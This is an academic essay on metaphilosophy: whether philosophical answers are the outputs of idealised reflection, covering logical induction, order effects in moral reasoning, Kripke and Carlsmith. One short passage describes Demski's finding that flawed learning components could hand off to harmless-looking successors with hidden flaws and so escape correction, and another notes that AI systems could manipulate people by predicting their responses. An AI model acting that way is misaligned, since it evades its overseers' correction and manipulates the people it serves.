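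*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to a machine that can keep revising its answer. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, halts to give its answer. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a more general machine that can revise its earlier output and need never halt. It solves a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct. Someone who knows that the machine solves the problem still doesn't know when it will make its last revision, or whether its current answer is correct. Wei Dai thinks philosophy is a lot like this, because people keep changing their minds as new arguments appear and never really know when they have reached the right answer.

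A machine that simply copied Ann's latest verdict would be one of Schmidhuber's machines. If she settled on 1, it would eventually write 1 and never change it. A logical inductor, by contrast, might never get close to certainty about whether Ann settles on 1. It does much better on questions about her verdict at a particular time, such as the sentence "Ann's verdict at step 2ⁿ is 1", priced on day n. If Ann settles on 1, all but finitely many of these sentences are theorems, because running the program for long enough proves them. By provability induction, their prices then approach 1. The inductor can therefore become almost certain of Ann's verdict at each of these steps, however distant, while its price for "Ann settles on 1" stays at 0.8 forever.

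A defender of the computation view could say that this is good enough, because someone who can predict what she would think after any stated amount of reflection has most of what she could want from a philosophical answer. This seems right for practical purposes, but she never gets a signal that the question is settled. Mathematicians get that signal from a proof, but Wei Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that is enough for every philosophical problem.

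The comparison with Schmidhuber's machine is also rather generous to philosophy, since a machine that keeps editing forever has not solved anything. Dai suggests how philosophy could do the same. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating some hidden state that changes how a person proposes and evaluates them. If Ann's standards change as she thinks, a verdict that has survived a million steps of criticism may fail under her next standards, and nothing in this account ensures that her standards ever stop changing.

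The hidden state would also make J hard to write. Dai worries that a copy of Ann trained on everything she has said so far might match all of it and still converge to different answers later. A commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed with each other and with the people they modelled. Dai replied that the models could fail on whole classes of problems, and that nobody would test for this because nobody would have realised those problems exist.

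### When verdicts seldom arrive

Suppose Ann does stop at step T, but J's verdict on the nth story takes 2ⁿ steps to compute. The inductor assigns a probability to J's verdict on one story each day.

The unbiasedness from feedback theorem covers only stories spaced far enough apart that someone can work out the verdict on one before the inductor has to price the next. After the story on day 10, the next one that qualifies comes around day 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the one after that comes on a day whose number has about 300 digits. The theorem doesn't rule out the market being consistently overconfident about the stories in between.

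Some guarantees, including provability induction, hold however slow J is. If lucky believers never have knowledge, the inductor's prices will therefore eventually reflect that pattern. But the theorem sets no limit on how long this may take, and a trader that bets on the pattern cannot collect its winnings until the verdicts come in. In the first example, the luck trader made its $12 within fifty days. If each verdict took a thousand years, the trader would have had very little influence on the price of A when Gettier's paper appeared.

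Philosophers seem to be closer to the slow case. Wei Dai notes that people have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without finally solving them. Philosophers get plenty of reactions to particular stories, but it takes far longer to find out which would survive thorough reflection, and J is supposed to return only those.

The verdicts that do arrive may also be less informative than they look, because many philosophical cases are variations on one another. There are many Gettier cases, for example, in which someone has good reasons for a belief but is right by luck. If Ann's verdict on all of them depends on whether luck rules out knowledge, then a thousand such verdicts amount to one test. A philosopher's record on these cases would then be as hard to interpret as a forecaster's record on sentences that come in ever larger groups, where the sentences in each group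 are either all true or all false.

In the extreme case, the deductive process never lists any verdict on a story. There are then always some worlds where J returns 1 for the story and others where it returns 0, so the bet never pays out. For the market, this is no different from a question that has no answer.

### When the judgements conflict

The sentences in these examples are reports about Ann. "J(Smith) = 0" means that she would say Smith doesn't know. These reports cannot contradict each other, because a program returns only one result for each input. But a philosopher wants to know whether Smith *knows*, so someone could object that the inductor is only doing psychology.

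One response is to let the deductive process list Ann's judgements themselves. Suppose she has just read Gettier and for the moment accepts all of these:

1. Anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge.
2. Smith has a justified true belief.
3. Smith does not have knowledge.

Once the process has listed them, along with what the general principle implies about Smith, no world makes all the listed sentences true. A trader exploits a market only if the trader's possible net worth has no upper limit, and from that day on there are no worlds in which to measure it. Before that day the trader had made only a limited number of trades, so its possible gains were limited too. No trader therefore exploits the market, whatever its prices are, and even a market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at three cents forever would be a logical inductor.

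Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by assuming a consistent theory, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for Ann. Most people's opinions conflict somewhere, and they usually still reason quite well about everything else. When they notice a conflict, they give up an opinion. A deductive process by definition never loses a sentence, so Ann cannot give up a judgement in the formal model. How she ought to choose which one to give up is a further problem.

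### Learning when no judgement is final

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) asks how anyone could learn a standard of correctness when every source of information about it might be mistaken. He wants AI systems to be able to do this, but his main example is a child learning a language. The child hears slips of the tongue along with correct speech. Adults can usually, but not always, tell whether a sentence is correct, and the grammar rules they can state have exceptions that nobody has managed to list. Yet nearly everyone learns the language. Demski compares linguists with philosophers because both struggle for years to find a definition that fits something people apply fluently.

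He considers two existing ways to avoid treating a judgement as certain. In a *Jeffrey update*, the teacher tells the learner what probability to adopt. Ann might instruct it to make "Smith knows" 10% probable, whatever it thought before. With *virtual evidence*, she specifies only how strongly her judgement counts as evidence, such as nine to one against. This would move a learner from 50% to 10%, or from 90% to 50%. In both cases, later evidence can outweigh her judgement. For example, evidence of 27 to one in favour would raise a learner at 10% to 75%, because the odds go from 1:9 to 3:1. But once a deductive process has listed "Smith does not know", no evidence can reopen the question.

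Demski thinks these methods are still incomplete because they don't let a learner change its mind about what a judgement *meant*. A learner might discover that a teacher's answers are less reliable just before lunch, or that people use "weird" sometimes to mean unusual and sometimes to mean bad. In the survey about Paul's wife, the Bengali word *jáná* may have caused a misunderstanding of this kind.

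But if the learner can reinterpret its feedback, it needs a standard for doing so, and that standard might be mistaken too. It would have to learn the standard, the standard for learning the standard, and so on. Demski proposes a single system that learns at all of these levels at once. He builds it from *quantilizers*, procedures that take a collection of fairly safe options, rank them by some measure of value and pick at random from, say, the top 5%. They pick at random rather than always taking the top option because the measure of value may be wrong. In Demski's design, other quantilizers choose the collection of options, the measure of value and the percentage, and further quantilizers choose the ingredients for those. He looks for a stable result, one that another round of choosing would not change.

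The process can settle on many stable results, including absurd ones, depending on where it starts. Demski thinks the attempt mostly fails at reinterpreting feedback, because the system converts each piece of feedback into a change in its probabilities by a fixed rule, whatever it later learns about feedback. He also found that bad initial candidates could select harmless-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, so that nobody could correct the system by penalising the original candidates. In a later post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he says he is still fairly satisfied with his list of requirements but not with his explanation of why they matter.

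Demski's requirements fit reflective equilibrium much better than a deductive process does, since they leave every judgement open to revision. But this also means that nothing ever settles a bet. The traders in a logical inductor gain or lose money because the deductive process eventually rules out some worlds for good, and the theorems depend on this. One commenter under *Learning Normativity* suggested aiming to design a mechanism that nobody can expect to improve on, rather than to get the standard right, and Demski agreed. This somewhat resembles the logical induction criterion, which also requires only that nobody can find a certain kind of fault. Garrabrant and colleagues defined that fault exactly and proved that some market avoids it, but nobody has done either for Demski's learner.

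### Questions that the commitments leave open

J returns an answer for every story partly because it is defined to return 0 both when Ann would deny that the belief is knowledge and when she would still be undecided at step T. To see what happens to questions on which she has no view, it is better to drop J and treat her commitments as axioms. Suppose these axioms include many claims about kindness but neither imply nor rule out the sentence "this lie is kind".

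An inductor's price for "this lie is kind" approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, say 0.7. An inductor's limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the theory, so the completions in which the lie is kind have a total weight of 0.7. But Ann's commitments don't determine these weights. Assume for simplicity that the axioms never mention this lie. We can then make a new market that swaps "this lie is kind" and "this lie is not kind" in each sentence and uses the old market's price for the result. The swap doesn't change the established sentences, because they don't mention the lie. If a trader could exploit the new market, another could exploit the old one by making the swapped trades. So the new market is also a logical inductor, and its price for "this lie is kind" approaches 0.3.

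If the original limit had been exactly 0.5, the swap would have left it unchanged, but inductors can't always treat open questions like tosses of a fair coin. If there were an endless series of lies that the axioms never mentioned, and all inductors had the same limiting prices, then swapping "kind" and "not kind" for any of these lies would never change those prices. Every pattern of answers for the first n lies would therefore have a probability of 1/2ⁿ, or 1/1,024 for the first ten. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of "the first n lies are all kind" stays above some fixed positive number, no matter how large n is. (They need this theorem, *uniform non-dogmatism*, so that an inductor can give a positive probability to a theory with infinitely many axioms.) Since 1/2ⁿ eventually falls below any positive number, some inductors must differ for ever, even though they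 have the same axioms and unlimited time and make no mistakes.

Floridi (2013), in *What Is a Philosophical Question?*, argues that questions are philosophical when they allow roughly this kind of permanent disagreement. Alice and Bob may disagree about whether to hold a party on Friday or Saturday even if both are well informed, rational and honest and have made every relevant observation and calculation. Floridi calls such questions *open*. How many people came to the party is not an open question, because if Alice and Bob disagree about it, at least one of them is misinformed or confused. Whether there will be a financial crisis next year is not open either, because people disagree about it only for lack of information. Floridi counts the choice of day as a philosophical question, but only in the uninteresting way that "Does 2 + 2 = 4?" is a mathematical one. The philosophical questions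 that matter, such as what makes a life good, are open questions whose answers affect the answers to many other questions.

He offers a test. If Bob tells Alice that eight people are coming to the party, it would be silly for her to ask again. But if she asks why they are having it on Saturday, then however many facts and proofs he gives her, she can still reasonably reply, "Yes, but *why* on Saturday?"

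Floridi took the idea of classifying questions by the resources needed to answer them from computational complexity theory. But he regards classifying philosophical problems by their computational complexity as an outdated dream, which he associates with Leibniz. So he disagrees with Wei Dai, who thinks philosophy is slow because its problems are so complex in this sense. Floridi thinks more calculation would not help. In his view, people answer open questions with what he calls *noetic* resources, which include their beliefs, language, culture, memories and ways of thinking, and they design the answers instead of discovering them.

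His evidence that the questions are open *in principle* is fairly weak. He points out that people constantly face questions such as whether Bob should propose to Alice, and that it is hard to deny these are open. But people who disagree about them have never finished all the relevant calculations, which could also explain their disagreement.

The computation view can also accommodate much of what he says. Most of Alice's noetic resources are part of her specification. If her beliefs, memories and values fix what she would conclude about the party after T steps of thought, then her conclusion is the result of a calculation, and so is Bob's. Their conclusions may differ because their specifications differ, without either person being irrational.

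Floridi's test is harder to answer. Suppose the deductive process outputs J(Smith) = 0. Ann can still sensibly ask, "Yes, I would say that he doesn't know, but does he?" Floridi notes that this resembles G. E. Moore's argument that however someone defines "good" in natural terms, it remains reasonable to ask whether the things that fit the definition are good. A larger T might answer Ann's question if she is only asking for more reflection. But if she could reasonably ask it for any T, J does not compute the answer to her question.

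In the formal model, designing an answer corresponds to adding an axiom. Ann can add "this lie is kind" to her axioms, and an inductor's prices conditional on that sentence will form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. She could just as well add "this lie is not kind". Floridi is not a relativist, because he insists that people can assess the merits of different answers to an open question. But the logical induction criterion gives Ann no reason to prefer either axiom.

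## When the order of reflection changes the conclusion

If Ann has no commitments that bear on a particular lie, she can call it kind or unkind without contradicting herself. But people who think about philosophy often accept several claims that can't all be true, and they have to give one up. If which claim Ann gives up depends on the order in which she hears the same arguments, her commitments and the arguments don't determine by themselves what she concludes.

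### Arguments that work in both directions

In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai suspects that someone who considered the same moral arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, might reach entirely different conclusions. In the discussion under the post, he treats avoiding this as a minimum standard for careful reasoning, one that checked proofs meet.

One of Dai's examples comes from an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, who had argued that people should multiply their concern for one stranger by the number of strangers in need. Dai observed that they could also divide their concern for the whole group by that number. Suppose a woman would pay $100 to save one stranger's sight and $1,000 to save the sight of a million strangers, and then accepts that every stranger's sight matters equally. If she starts from the single stranger and multiplies, saving the million is worth $100 million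 to her, far more than she owns. If she starts from the million and divides, saving each stranger is worth a tenth of a cent. Both calculations are correct and rest on the same principle, but the one she does first may determine whether she gives away most of her income or stops giving to strangers at all.

A commenter objected that moral arguments can be valid. If every lie is wrong and this statement would be a lie, then making it would be wrong, regardless of anyone's mood. Another commenter replied that someone who would rather lie to a terrorist than hand over nuclear launch codes will conclude that a premise was false. Because the argument is valid, she cannot accept both premises and reject the conclusion, but its validity doesn't determine which of these she should give up.

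The commenter who compared moral philosophers to the Pythagoreans thought that the Pythagoreans' answers probably also varied with their state of mind and the framing of a problem. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a subject has no answers because people reason about it erratically. But it is of limited use to a defender of the computation view. Whether the square root of 2 is irrational never depended on what the Pythagoreans would have concluded, whereas the answers to Ann's questions are supposed to follow from her own concepts and values. If reflecting on those in different orders leads her to different conclusions, it is unclear what else could make one of the conclusions correct.

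Dai adds that people looking for the correct decision theory also lack a precise standard, but they can expect the right theory to be fairly simple, which guides their search. If human values are complicated, moral philosophers can't rely on simplicity in the same way.

### When the order makes no difference

Someone simplifying (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) can add up either bracket first, getting 5 × (4 + 1) or (2 + 3) × 5. Both lead to 5 × 5 and then 25. Computer scientists use the term *confluence* for the property that any two lines of reasoning from the same starting point can be continued to a common conclusion. If confluence holds and every line of reasoning eventually stops, each starting point leads to exactly one end point. If there were two, confluence would require that they could be continued to a common conclusion, but an end point can't be continued.

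Proofs from fixed axioms have this common-conclusion property because mathematicians never have to take a theorem back. If one proves A and another proves B, each can still prove the other's theorem, so both can end up with A and B. But reflection often requires people to give up something they had accepted. If Ann drops a principle, she may lose a premise she needed for the conclusion she would otherwise have reached.

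Dai's image of a random walk combines two separate worries: that reflection is random, and that its conclusion depends on the order in which arguments are considered. A person who tosses a coin to decide which bracket to add up first will still arrive at 25, so randomness doesn't always affect the conclusion. Order can also matter when nothing is random, since someone who works through a list of arguments in strict alphabetical order might have reached a different conclusion by starting from the end.

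### Three ways out of one contradiction

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a man with three moral opinions that don't fit together. They come from a well-known argument by Peter Singer. Suppose Ann holds them too:

1. *p*: It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
2. *If p then q*: If that is wrong, it is also wrong to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
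3. *Not-q*: It is not wrong to buy the suit.

Vallinder (2018) calls beliefs like these *implicitly inconsistent* in *Bayesian Variations*, a thesis on degrees of belief. He gives the example of a man who believes that it will rain tomorrow, that he won't go for a run if it rains, and that he will go for a run. The man doesn't believe any sentence together with its negation, but he could derive such a pair from his beliefs.

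Ann can restore consistency by dropping any one of her three opinions. Suppose her rule is to keep whatever she has already worked out and reject any later claim that contradicts it.

| What Ann considers first | What she concludes | What she then rejects |
|---|---|---|
| *p* and *if p then q* | Buying the suit is wrong | *Not-q* |
| *p* and *not-q* | The two cases differ morally | *If p then q* |
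| *If p then q* and *not-q* | Letting the child drown is not wrong | *p* |

Few people would be happy with the last row, but the rule leads to it if *p* comes last. Ann considers the same three claims and follows the same rule each time, yet she reaches three different conclusions. The rule doesn't let her move from one conclusion to another, because she would have to accept a claim whose negation she has already accepted. The common-conclusion property therefore fails.

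A cautious defender of the computation view might count only the conclusions that all three end points share. None of Ann's original opinions about the suit is among them. Ann ends up believing *p* and *q*, or *p* and *not-q*, or *not-p* and *not-q*, so she never thinks that it is wrong to buy the suit but fine to let the child drown. All three end points therefore share the conclusion "if buying the suit is wrong, letting the child drown is wrong", provided we read "if … then" as ruling out only the case where the first part is true and the second is false. They also share her opinions on unrelated matters, such as her belief that people should keep their promises.

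This fallback preserves many of Ann's opinions, but none on the questions she was wondering about. What it preserves also depends on how she divides up her opinions. If she had held "*p*, and people should keep their promises" as a single commitment, she would have lost both halves on the route that rejects *p*, so the duty to keep promises would no longer survive at every end point.

Holding probabilities instead of firm opinions doesn't remove the difficulty. At most two of the three claims can be true together, so consistent probabilities for them cannot add up to more than 2. If Ann starts 90% confident in each, her total is 2.7 and she has to lower it. If she has no reason to favour one claim over another, she can give each at most two thirds. She gets the same figure by giving each end point a one-in-three chance, since each claim is true at two of the three. Unlike someone who gives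 an unproven theorem a probability of two thirds, Ann has already drawn the relevant consequences, and no further deduction would tell her which claim to drop.

But people are seldom equally attached to all their opinions. If forced to choose, Carlsmith's character would give up the claim that the two cases are morally alike. If Ann is also consistently more willing to give up some opinions than others, she can drop the one she is least attached to, whatever order she heard them in. Her specification would then contain a ranked list of commitments. The order still matters if hearing one claim first makes her more attached to it.

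### Simulated reflection

The search for reflective equilibrium is complicated enough that it is hard to tell by argument alone how often it leads to different results. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a computer model of it.

An agent in the model has a fixed stock of sentences about some topic and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. At any time it has a set of *commitments*, the sentences it accepts, and a *theory*, a set of principles meant to organise them. Commitments and principles differ more in role than in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person's judgements can be as general as any principle, but they are what she actually thinks, while principles are proposed ways of representing what she thinks.

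The agent scores each combination of commitments and theory on three things:

- *Account* is higher when the theory implies what the agent accepts and nothing else.
- *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles have many consequences.
- *Faithfulness* is higher when the agent has kept more of its initial commitments.

The total score is a weighted average of these. The agent first holds its commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest score. Then it holds the theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither step changes anything.

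For example, suppose an agent starts with three commitments. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third commitments but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts this principle and concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. With enough weight on faithfulness, it would instead keep all three commitments and accept a less elegant theory.

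Beisbart and colleagues prove that the agent's score never falls and that the process always ends, because there are only finitely many combinations to choose from and the agent can't keep improving its score forever. This rules out an endless random walk in the model, but the proof depends on the sentences, arguments and weights staying fixed. Wei Dai was worried about people who keep meeting new arguments and whose standards may shift as they think.

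Even here, two options sometimes have exactly the same score, and the agent picks one at random. Later simulations of the model tested how much this matters, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments with two random sets of initial commitments for each, or 26,000 starting points. From 13,621 of these, the agent could reach a *full* equilibrium, a state with the highest possible score in which the theory implies exactly what the agent accepts. In 10,440 of those cases, about 77%, it could reach only one such equilibrium. In the other 23%, it could reach different full equilibria from the same initial commitments, depending on how it broke ties.

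Agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, the two agents faced the same arguments with different initial commitments, and each had exactly one full equilibrium available. Both agents reached the same equilibrium in only 648 of these pairs, about 27%. The process generally increased agreement but usually didn't make it complete.

We shouldn't treat these percentages as estimates for human beings. The sentences had no content and the initial commitments were random, whereas people who grow up together share many of their opinions. But the simulated agents also had only a handful of sentences to consider. With a hundred sentences, each of which an agent can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions and probably many more ties. The agents could also see every argument from the beginning, whereas people meet arguments one after another,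 which gives them at least one more way to diverge that the simulations don't test.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used another model to study whole communities. Their model guaranteed that every agent would reach its own equilibrium. They tried many restrictions on how the agents could deliberate, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a few equilibria. This is a small problem for the version of the computation view on which each person works out her own values, and a bigger one for anyone who thinks that philosophical answers follow from concepts all speakers share.

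### How order affects professional philosophers

Philosophers might resist the influence of order, since they know the standard cases well and have thought about the principles behind them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in a study, published in 2012, of more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and larger groups of other academics and of people outside academia. Everyone judged pairs of moral scenarios, including one in which a person diverts a trolley and one in which he pushes a man in front of it.

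Participants who read about the push first were more likely to give the two cases the same rating, and the order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm intended as a means differently from harm merely foreseen. The order of the earlier scenarios substantially influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed.

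In a second study, published in 2015, they looked for conditions that would make the effect disappear. They again used trolley cases, and added a problem in which people choose between two responses to a disease outbreak. People are known to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were at least as susceptible as other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the problems, who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issue.

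Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected in 2015 that many order effects are harmless. What someone learns from one case can change her answer to the next, just as one witness's testimony can change a juror's view of another witness. Order becomes a problem when people have considered all the same material but its order still affects their final opinions. The result about general principles is evidence of this problem, because participants had read every scenario before they were asked about any principle. The differences between their ratings of individual cases are weaker evidence.

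Other critics have questioned how much these effects matter. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that framing can have a statistically clear effect even when most people would give the same answer under either framing. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases.

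These experiments show that people's reasoning diverges easily, even among experts. But they all lasted minutes, while the computation view concerns what someone would think after far more reflection. They don't show whether the experts could have reached the same conclusion by reasoning further. Having two groups of philosophers spend years on the same arguments in different orders would settle the question, but nobody has run that experiment.

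### Which rule a person is following

A defender could accept that Ann's verdicts vary with order and attribute some of the variation to error. If she rejects *not-q* after reading Singer in the morning but rejects *if p then q* when she is tired, perhaps only the morning verdict reflects how she really reasons. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem for anyone who tries to find a person's real rule in her dispositions.

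Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her earlier sums all fit both rules.

Kripke has two objections to the obvious reply that she meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she could read them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Second, her dispositions include mistakes. If she often forgets to carry a digit, and her dispositions determine what she means, then she means some odd operation for which those answers are correct. One could appeal instead to the answers she would give with unlimited memory and no mistakes, but to know which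 of her answers are mistakes, one must already know which operation she means.

Ann's habits of reflection raise the same two difficulties. Some arguments are too long for her to follow, and she is disposed to respond to the same arguments differently on different days. A defender needs to know what procedure she was trying to follow before calling the verdict she reached when tired a mistake. The same problem arose over whether Bob had miscalculated or was computing something different from what Sally was, but here one person gives both verdicts at different times of day.

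Kripke's problem applies equally to addition, so it can't show on its own that philosophy is less definite than arithmetic. But the usual responses work better for arithmetic. Kripke's own response, which he found in Wittgenstein, is that other people correct those who deviate. People's corrections of a sum nearly always agree, but people who correct Ann's view of the suit will disagree with each other. David Lewis suggested instead that some candidate meanings are more natural than others. Addition is simpler and more natural than quus, so when both fit what people do, addition is what they mean. If Wei Dai is right that human values may be complex, there may be no comparably simple rule that fits Ann's reflection, and several complicated ones may fit it equally well.

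### Making the procedure part of the specification

A defender's best reply is to enlarge the specification again. It already contains Ann's concepts, values and general standards of evidence. It could also contain her way of reflecting, including which arguments she would consider first, how she would weigh a principle against a case, and how she would handle a tie. If all of that is fixed, it doesn't matter that other procedures would reach different conclusions, because they aren't hers. Her conclusion is the output of one procedure run on one set of inputs, so it is as definite as a digit of pi.

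Carlsmith considers almost exactly this position. He had been inclined to think that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He observes that people who hope this will settle every question tend to assume that each of us is already carrying out a determinate plan for working out our values. If so, uncertainty about one's values would be logical uncertainty about what the plan will produce.

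He doubts that most people have such a plan. Very few have an explicit one, and an implicit one may vary with circumstances. Suppose Bob's way of resolving his conflicts depends on the weather, what he had for breakfast, and which books he read first. Someone could ask Bob which circumstances best reflect how he wants to make up his mind, but his answer might depend on the weather too.

Carlsmith considers several ways to identify the right procedure and finds a problem with each. One is to choose the procedure Ann favours now, but she may be torn between procedures as well as between verdicts. Telling her to use the best one is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on the question using the best system. And if her favoured way of balancing principles against cases would lead her to give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably conclude from that result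 that the procedure is flawed.

A procedure is not right just because Ann would favour it after reflection, since that test is too easy to pass. Someone who has been brainwashed may sincerely believe that the brainwashing helped her see the truth. At any of the three end points in the suit example, Ann can look back and approve of the route she took, because it led to what she now believes.

The procedure might instead be independent of the person's attitudes, such as learning every relevant fact. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. She will think it showed her something important if she reads it, and that she avoided being corrupted if she doesn't. The facts about the novel don't settle which is right. Full information would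 also require a mind vastly larger than a human one, and Carlsmith isn't sure he should defer to a creature the size of a galaxy merely because it began as him. It might want to fill the universe with something he could not understand, and insist that preferring a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake.

More checking has no natural stopping point either. If ten copies of Carlsmith spent a thousand years on each step, he would wonder why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

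He allows that a wide range of procedures might converge, or at least agree on some points. He doubts that many of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. This applies the strategy of counting only common conclusions to procedures instead of single arguments. Like the original strategy, it excludes absurd answers but may leave difficult questions open.

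A commenter under the essay argued that someone with firm convictions can lose a great deal by betting on convergence. If she defers to a procedure whose result turns out to be arbitrary, she may have to give up something she already considers worth fighting for. The commenter was rejecting the argument that people lose nothing by making this bet, since whoever trusts the procedures learns something if they converge, and every outcome is equally good if they don't.

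Carlsmith concludes that people must make some choices that create their values instead of discovering them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to accept that self's authority, even if every procedure led to it. A defender of the computation view can't easily say this, because if the friend is right to refuse, either the calculation's output was not the answer, or the refusal is part of the calculation and the calculation had not finished.

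Including the procedure in the specification makes the answers definite for anyone who has a definite procedure, but it lets them depend on things that Ann herself would consider irrelevant. She would not accept that buying the suit is wrong *because* it happened to be raining when she first read Singer. The defender can respond by requiring that her conclusions not vary with the weather or the order of her reading. But that just requires her reasoning to have the common-conclusion property, and the dispute was about whether it does.

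### A way of reasoning that is merely ours

Carlsmith returned to the subject in his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which describes much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. He asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and suspects there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to this question. Even people who start from the same values may reach different verdicts if they refine their concepts differently. But he thinks someone can still care which way she extends her concepts, because one of the ways is her own.

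This position is more modest than the claim that every careful reasoner would reach the same answer. Similarly, a person could have grown up speaking a different language, but that gives her no reason to let a stranger finish her sentences in it. If Carlsmith is right, a philosophical answer can still have value for the person who reaches it, even if other reasoners reach different ones.

He points out that a concept is often hard to separate from the method of extending it. When two philosophers apply "honest" differently to a new case, they may have started with different concepts or extended the same concept in different ways, and there may be no fact about which. On the computation view, this difficulty is a reason to include the method in the specification. It also makes it harder to tell whether a change of mind is a discovery about the old concept or a switch to a new one.

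The essay gives a reason not to exaggerate the stakes. When it becomes unclear whether a concept applies, the question often matters less too. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make her unsure may also make her care less about the answer.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of an exception. He expects advanced AI systems to be able to predict how people will respond to almost anything the systems tell them. Such a system could ask people whether some way of influencing them counts as manipulation, but it might predict that they would say yes to one description of the situation and no to another. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants, including experts, gave different answers to the same questions because of much cruder differences in presentation. A system that could predict people's answers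 could not get a neutral one, because its choice of how to ask would influence what they said.

Wei Dai, replying to the essay, thinks that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong because they disagree so much with each other. In his view, anyone building such a system could either give it their own philosophical tradition, which would impose that tradition on everyone else, or have it reproduce or compromise between all traditions. He finds neither option acceptable. His premise is open to question, because people who disagree need not be mistaken if ways of extending concepts are contingent. But even if nobody is mistaken, the builder still has to choose what to reproduce, and this problem can arise with a single person. If Ann would resolve her conflict about the suit in three different ways on three different days, someone building a machine that reasons as she does would first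 have to decide which day to copy.

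## Deciding how to act and how long to think

Ann's dying uncle asks her whether his son ever forgave him. The son did not. She can tell her uncle the truth or a comforting lie, and she has to choose long before she could finish reflecting on whether a lie can be kind. On the computation view, she can treat her uncertainty about the verdict she would eventually reach like any other uncertainty that bears on her choice. She can also consider whether to think for longer, which takes time and effort but may lead her to choose better.

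### What an argument is worth

Suppose Ann is 60% confident that reflection would favour telling the truth and 40% confident that it would favour lying. The option that reflection would favour is worth 10 units to her, and the other is worth nothing. If she has to act now, she should tell the truth, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

She could instead spend the evening on an argument she has not yet worked through. Suppose that such arguments support the right option 80% of the time. There is a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance that telling the truth is right and the argument supports it, and a 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 chance that lying is right but the argument supports telling the truth. The argument therefore has a 0.56 chance of supporting the truth and a 0.44 chance of supporting the lie. If it supports the truth, her confidence that telling the truth is right should rise to 0.48/0.56, or about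 0.86. If it supports the lie, her confidence that lying is right should rise to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Either way she should do what the argument supports, so she will choose correctly 80% of the time and can expect 8 units, 2 more than if she acts now. Working through the argument is therefore worth up to 2 units of effort.

Working through the argument is useful only because it might change her mind. If the argument were right only 60% of the time, she would tell the truth whatever it supported, so she would spend an evening on it and gain nothing.

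I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who responds to it rationally, and he later urged people to take into account the time and effort that thinking takes. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to the steps of a computer program. They treated each calculation as an action. Its value is how much it is expected to improve the program's final choice, minus the loss caused by the delay.

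Ann can use the same method to decide when to stop thinking. If the first argument supports the lie, a second one that is equally reliable and independent of the first would raise her expected result from 7.3 to 8, so it is worth about 0.7 units. If the first supports the truth, a second is worth nothing, because even if it supported the lie, she would still be 60% confident in the truth and her choice would not change. But two more arguments that both supported the lie would cut her confidence in the truth to 27%, enough to change her choice, and this possibility makes the pair worth about 0.6 units. Ann may therefore stop too soon if she considers only the next argument. She may also think for too long if she counts three variations on one thought experiment as three arguments, since they are not independent.

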